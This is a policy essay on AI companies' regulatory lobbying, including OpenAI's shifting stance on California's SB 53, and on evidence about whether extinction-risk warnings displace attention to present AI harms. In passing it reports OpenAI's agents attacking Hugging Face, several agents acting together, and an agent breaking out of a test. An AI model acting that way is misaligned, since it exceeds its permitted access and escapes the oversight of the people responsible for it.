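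Anthropic and OpenAI responded differently to California's SB 53, the milder law that Governor Newsom signed in September 2025. It requires AI companies with annual revenue of at least $500 million to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, including the risk that a model evades human control. They must also report serious incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Anthropic endorsed the bill shortly before it passed. OpenAI lobbied against it, according to *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). In an August 2025 letter to Newsom, OpenAI (2025) asked California not to duplicate European and federal requirements. It argued that large firms could absorb the costs of many state rules but that young companies often could not.

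Anthropic's position matched its warnings, and the law applies to Anthropic. The revenue threshold exempts the start-ups that Sacks said he wanted to protect. But Anthropic already published a safety policy, so the main duty added little burden, and its endorsement fits the kind of support Wei's interviewee described. Anthropic probably did lose goodwill in the White House by endorsing the law, which is a serious matter for a company that wants government contracts.

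By August 2026, a month after its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring better cybersecurity and monitoring of models during training and testing. Darren Kimura, whose company sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that this could make it harder for smaller developers to compete if the rules ever applied to them. He added that the protections might still be necessary.

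In his 9 September post, *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) listed SB 53 among the laws OpenAI "has supported", without mentioning that the company had first lobbied against it. He did admit that OpenAI had not endorsed some California bills in the past, and said it had reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI's capabilities. OpenAI's attitude to state laws in general had also changed. In 2025 it warned of a "patchwork" of state rules, but in July 2026 *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (Lehane, 2026) praised California, New York and Illinois for moving towards a common baseline.

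The national rules Lehane called for in September include compulsory testing, independent assessment and incident reports. They are closer to what Guha and colleagues recommended than to the licences Altman proposed in 2023. Lehane wrote that the rules should apply only to the "handful of well-resourced laboratories" with the most capable models, and should not entrench incumbents. He also wanted the rules to depend on a model's capabilities, but he expects models from elsewhere to approach today's frontier. Legislators would therefore have to decide whether to raise the threshold as AI improves. Raising it would leave today's dangerous capabilities uncovered. Keeping it fixed would eventually bring smaller developers under the rules, and only then would OpenAI's proposal protect incumbents from competition.

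| Company and date | Public position | Request to officials | Likely effect on the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2022–23 | AI needs global regulation | Keep general-purpose models out of the EU's high-risk category | Fewer duties for its products |
| OpenAI, May 2023 | AI could cause serious harm if things go wrong | License the most capable models | New duties, but perhaps fewer competitors |
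| OpenAI, 2025 | Regulation should not slow American companies down | No approval before release; no duplicate state rules | Fewer duties |
| Anthropic, 2025 | Its policy head is "deeply afraid" | Pass SB 53 | Modest new duties; conflict with the White House |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Voluntary commitments are not enough | Compulsory testing, assessment and reporting | New duties, similar to some of its existing practices |

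AB 1864, one of the California bills that OpenAI endorsed that day, shows how hard it is to judge a company's motives. It would require companies that make synthetic DNA to follow federal screening standards. The bill may well be good policy, since Guha and colleagues had argued that controlling laboratories and suppliers might prevent bioweapons better than restricting language models would, but it would also put the cost on another industry.

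### Telling sincere warnings from strategic ones

The most useful evidence would be private records of what executives believe. Internal messages showing that they thought extinction absurd while warning senators about it would prove the charge. If the records showed them privately planning for extinction risk, the charge would look much weaker. Court cases and former employees sometimes reveal such records. Minutes of lobbying meetings would also be useful, because Wei and colleagues note that many companies that support regulation in public are much less supportive in private.

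The next best evidence that a company believes its own warning is that it sometimes gives up money or time because of it, including when no scandal forces it to. OpenAI says that stronger security for training and testing has caused "great cost and delays" to its research. That is some evidence of seriousness, but the company reported this itself and was recovering from an attack by its own agents. A better test would be whether it supports a law that lets the government block its models, a power that Senate negotiators had discussed. Lehane said only that OpenAI expected to back legislation that "materially raises the safety bar". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had given millions to a campaign against strict rules.

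Extinction warnings can serve the companies even when the people giving them are sincere. Someone who fears that careless people will build superintelligence may decide that a careful company should build it first. That company needs investors, customers and influence in government, so its founder's fear becomes a reason to pursue what an ambitious executive would want anyway. The founder can be honest about the danger and still overestimate how much the world needs their company.

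People outside the companies can make the problem worse without being dishonest. A former congressional staff member told Wei that companies support academics "who genuinely have ideological commitments" that match their interests, so they don't need to pay anyone to change their views. Journalists and officials make a similar selection when they invite famous executives to discuss extinction and leave out less famous scientists who agree with the executives. The audience then hears far more from people with something to sell, though each speaker may be sincere.

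A legislator can judge a proposal from Altman or Amodei by asking whether the rule would bind the company that suggested it, whether a new competitor could comply, and whether someone the company does not pay could check the results. These questions are more useful than asking what either man privately believes, which the legislator doesn't need to know.

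## Whether extinction risk crowds out present harms

Even a sincere warning about extinction could do damage if it drew officials' attention away from people whom AI is already harming. In 2023, *Nature* published an editorial urging people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" when AI poses risks today. The groups that objected to the Bletchley guest list made a similar complaint. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* cites a House of Lords committee that thought apocalyptic fears were exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers.

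Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, analyse the argument that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. Critics who make this argument say that such talk increases investment in AI, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies steer discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for systems that don't exist yet. Swoboda and colleagues, one of whom works at the Future of Life Institute, find little evidence that it has any of these effects. They add that even if it did, it would not necessarily distract from present harms, because more attention to one kind of risk need not mean less for another.

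Whether extinction risk crowds out present harms depends on whose attention is at stake. A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about deepfakes, but a committee has a limited number of hearings and a ministry has a limited budget. Evidence about public concern therefore can't establish whether extinction risk displaces present harms in officials' attention, laws or spending.

### What the public worries about

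The best evidence on public concern comes from three online experiments with 10,800 participants, reported in Hoes and Gilardi (2025), *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*. The samples were 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and another 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five headlines with their opening lines about catastrophic risks, another read five about current problems such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about AI's benefits. A control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

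Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing existential and immediate harms. The later experiments also asked how likely each was within ten years and how large its impact would be. In the February and June experiments, people who had read about existential threats rated AI as more capable of causing them, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. They did not consistently rate AI as less capable of causing immediate harms. In the June experiment, participants thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than existential ones, regardless of which headlines they had read.

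One result did suggest that extinction risk distracts people from present harms. In May, people who had read the existential headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This fell just short of statistical significance after a correction for testing many hypotheses. In June the difference was 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which could easily be chance. The reported p-value implies a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the June data are compatible with a fall of up to 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. If reading about extinction makes people take present harms less seriously, the effect is probably very small.

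The experiments may still have missed some distraction, because they tested only whether people play down present harms, such as biased software, when asked about them. The question itself reminds people of the harm, so the results don't show whether they would have thought of it unprompted. Participants also read five headlines once, whereas real coverage lasts for years.

Hoes said in a University of Zurich press release, *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, an essay on LessWrong, goes further and argues that the experiments show the distraction claim is untrue. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a research review, is more cautious. It treats the result as evidence against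 a simple account of distraction in individuals, but leaves open the effects on agenda-setting, funding and regulators' attention.

### Which risks move people to act

Worry does not always lead to political action. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages about AI would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting their representative. The researchers wrote 18 messages, three for each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages.

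Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction scored moderately well, and those about inequality and mental health scored lower. Messages about existential risk came last overall, and last or second to last in most demographic groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked them fourth.

The method forces people to choose, which makes it closer to politics than separate ratings are. But it measures only relative appeal, so someone who always picked the jobs message might also sign a petition about extinction. The study did not ask anyone to sign one. The result for jobs is also less clear than it looks, because people in focus groups cared deeply about their jobs but rarely connected them with political action, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

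Trippenbach and colleagues work for advocacy and communications organisations that want stronger protection against catastrophic risks. They advise starting with harms people recognise and using the resulting pressure to win rules that also cover disasters. They point out that Google searches for "AI regulation" stayed near zero through the 2023 extinction statement and the Bletchley summit, then rose in August 2025 after news of a teenager's suicide linked to a chatbot. Public awareness of extinction risk increased after the incidents of summer 2026, so messages about existential risk might do better now than they did in the group's October 2025 survey.

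If the ranking still holds, politicians looking for votes have more reason to talk about jobs and children than about extinction. So if extinction risk crowds out present harms, the pressure is more likely to come from people with direct access to officials than from the public.

### What officials spend time on

Participants in Hoes and Gilardi's experiments never had to divide limited time among AI issues, as legislators and their staff do. If a committee has room for six AI hearings this year, a hearing on superintelligence takes a place that could have gone to hiring software, even if every member remains just as worried about hiring software. Staff who spend a month on a shutdown bill also have less time to work on deepfakes.

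To find out how officials prioritize extinction risk and present harms, researchers would need to count mentions of both in the same legislature over several years. Existing studies of debates and hearings cover only parts of this question.

The broadest of them, *Meeting the Coming Wave* (2026), examines speeches in 33 parliaments. Speeches about AI rose from 1.06% of substantive debate in 2023 to 1.70% in 2026, and the share of those speeches about work rose from 18.0% to 33.8%. Multiplying these figures shows that speech about AI and work roughly tripled, from 0.19% to 0.57% of all substantive debate. Speech about all other aspects of AI combined also grew, from about 0.87% to 1.13%. Warnings about extinction evidently did not stop parliamentarians from talking about jobs. But the work category also includes skills and productivity, so not all of these speeches were about harm, and the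 study does not show how much more time jobs would have received without the warnings.

Two smaller studies cover 2023, when extinction warnings first became prominent. In *Tech group uses AI to analyze AI hearing testimony from lawmakers* (2023), the technology industry group Chamber of Progress used software to sort testimony from 28 congressional hearings and found that Congress moved during the year from talk of a new federal agency towards specific harms and their remedies. The group had an interest in that finding, since many companies prefer narrow rules to a new regulator. In *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues had people read 74 Swedish opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023, and found more emphasis on short-term risks from 2022 onwards. Politicians wrote only 14 of the articles, so the study is better evidence about the debate around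 Swedish officials than about the officials themselves.

The industry's promises, rather than fear of extinction, may be displacing attention to present harms. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, studied six Senate subcommittee hearings from 2023 and 2024. She argues that senators pushed current harms aside because they accepted the industry's promises of enormous benefits, such as curing cancer. Senators and company witnesses also described AI as unstoppable and as part of a contest between American and Chinese values. On her account, these beliefs worked against limits of any kind. Senator Richard Blumenthal, for example, thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, yet he dismissed a pause as something that would not happen. Leach interprets themes without counting them, and two of the six hearings were about present concerns, namely journalism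 and election deepfakes. Still, her account fits the British records of ministers' meetings, which mention growth and infrastructure far more often than any kind of safety.

When legislators discuss extreme risks, present harms often come up in the same session. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (Rep. Min's office, 2026) describes a congressional roundtable in April 2026 that turned towards existential fears. Members also asked about federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots and about pornographic images that use a real person's likeness. In the Westminster debate of December 2025, which campaigners against extinction risk had helped to prepare, most backbenchers talked about present harms. These are only two sessions, but in both, the discussion of extreme risk gave members an occasion to raise other risks.

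A better study would take every AI hearing and debate in Congress and the British Parliament from 2021 to 2026 and record the minutes spent on present harms and on extinction risk. At least two people would classify each passage independently, with a separate category for subjects such as autonomous hacking that belong to both. The study should report minutes as well as shares. If a committee goes from 8 of 10 hearings on present harms to 12 of 20, their share falls from 80% to 60% even though the committee holds four more hearings on them.

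Researchers could then examine the hearings held after sudden warnings, such as the extinction statement of May 2023 or Jacob Coxon's post in September 2026. If hearings on discrimination or fraud fell below their earlier trend in committees that took up a warning, but not in similar committees that ignored it, that would be good evidence that the warning displaced them.

### Laws on both kinds of harm

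Congress has passed few binding rules for either kind of harm. The Emerging Technology Observatory's *Exploring AI legislation in Congress with AGORA* examines 147 AI-related enactments from January 2020 to March 2025, most of them from annual defence bills. They mainly commission studies, fund research or bring people together, and very few place concrete requirements on AI systems. Those that address risk most often focus on security, which includes military systems and ordinary cyber attacks.

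Researchers at MIT used a language model to classify about 1,000 documents from the same collection, most of them American federal proposals. Security weaknesses and privacy were among the best-covered subjects. The least covered included environmental harm and the concentration of power, which critics of extinction talk often raise. They also included the dangers of many AI agents acting together, as they did in the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers warn that the model tended to overstate how much the documents covered. Even so, neither side of the argument seems to dominate the agenda.

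Outcomes from recent legislation are mixed.

| Place and time | Frontier models | Present harms |
|---|---|---|
| California, September 2024 | SB 1047 vetoed | Several bills on deepfakes signed |
| California, autumn 2025 | SB 53 signed | Laws on companion chatbots and sexual deepfakes signed; bill on automated dismissal of workers vetoed |
| US Congress, 2025–26 | No safety law | Take It Down Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones |
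| European Union, 2025–26 | Duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025 | Duties for high-risk systems postponed; ban on AI-generated intimate images added |

The European case looks most like a trade-off, because Europe has rules for the most powerful models while people who face an unfair hiring tool must wait for protection. Duties for high-risk systems, which include software used to select job applicants and assess loans, were due in August 2026. A law that entered into force that July moved them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review. But the reasons for the delay were unrelated to extinction risk. The European Commission said the technical standards for compliance were not ready, and businesses had lobbied for more time. The same law also addressed a present harm by banning AI-generated intimate images.

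In California, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill on catastrophic risk, in the same month that he signed laws against deepfakes, the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts. A year later he signed laws of both kinds, including SB 53 on catastrophic risk. The cost to business explains his decisions better than the type of harm does. SB 53 applies to a few very rich developers, and hardly anyone defends sexual deepfakes. A bill on automated dismissal, which he vetoed, would have affected employers across the state. SB 1047 covered few companies, but its duties were much stricter than those in SB 53.

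Protections against extinction risk and present harms also share opponents. Donald Trump withdrew measures of both kinds when he revoked Joe Biden's executive order on AI. The ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation that the Senate rejected in 2025 would have threatened frontier safety laws and many protections for workers and consumers, so people worried about either kind of harm had reason to oppose it.

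Spending is a better place to look for displacement, because money spent on one project can't be spent on another. The British taskforce's turn towards frontier safety in 2023 is a weak example, because ministers had intended the money mainly for infrastructure and public services, not for work on discrimination.

The institute that grew out of the taskforce provides a clearer example. Its original remit included biased systems, but when ministers renamed it in 2025, they said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. They moved its focus away from a present harm and towards risks they considered more serious. Those were mostly forms of deliberate misuse, including fraud and child sexual abuse as well as weapons and cyber attacks, so the change did not simply favour future harms over present ones.

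### When present harms crowd out disasters

Focusing on present harms can also draw attention away from unlikely disasters, which have no victims yet to testify, sue or vote. *Big bang, low bar*, a reply to the Nature editorial, observes that some critics want to set existential risk aside, or defer it to the distant future, and discuss immediate risks instead. Officials who took that advice would be choosing to give existential risk less attention.

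*Regulating AI* (2026) offers some evidence of this imbalance in American states. It compares the reports of state AI committees with academic research on how people use computers. About 61% of the reports discussed discrimination and toxic content, close to the 70% of research papers that did. The reports put significantly less emphasis than the research on unlikely but severe dangers. The study's cutoff for significance was lenient, though, and would flag roughly one comparison in five by chance.

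People who want more attention for unlikely disasters can cite the expected number of deaths. At the one-in-a-thousand chance that Congressman Don Beyer mentioned, a catastrophe that killed all eight billion people would mean an expected loss of eight million lives, far more than most subjects of a congressional hearing involve. But nobody has measured that probability. If it were one in ten million, the expected loss would be 800 lives, and a committee might save more people by working on road safety. The calculation can justify attention to almost any imagined disaster, so officials also need to ask whether a proposed measure would make the disaster less likely.

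Some measures address only present harms or only extinction risk. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing biased or toxic material from training data, which would reduce discrimination but might do nothing about loss of control. Testing before release, independent audits and liability can help with both. Trippenbach and colleagues hope that public anger about present harms will produce rules of this kind, though they admit that legislators might stop at age limits for chatbots. A duty to report incidents could cover both a chatbot that encouraged a suicide and an agent that broke out of a test, provided the law defined an incident broadly enough.
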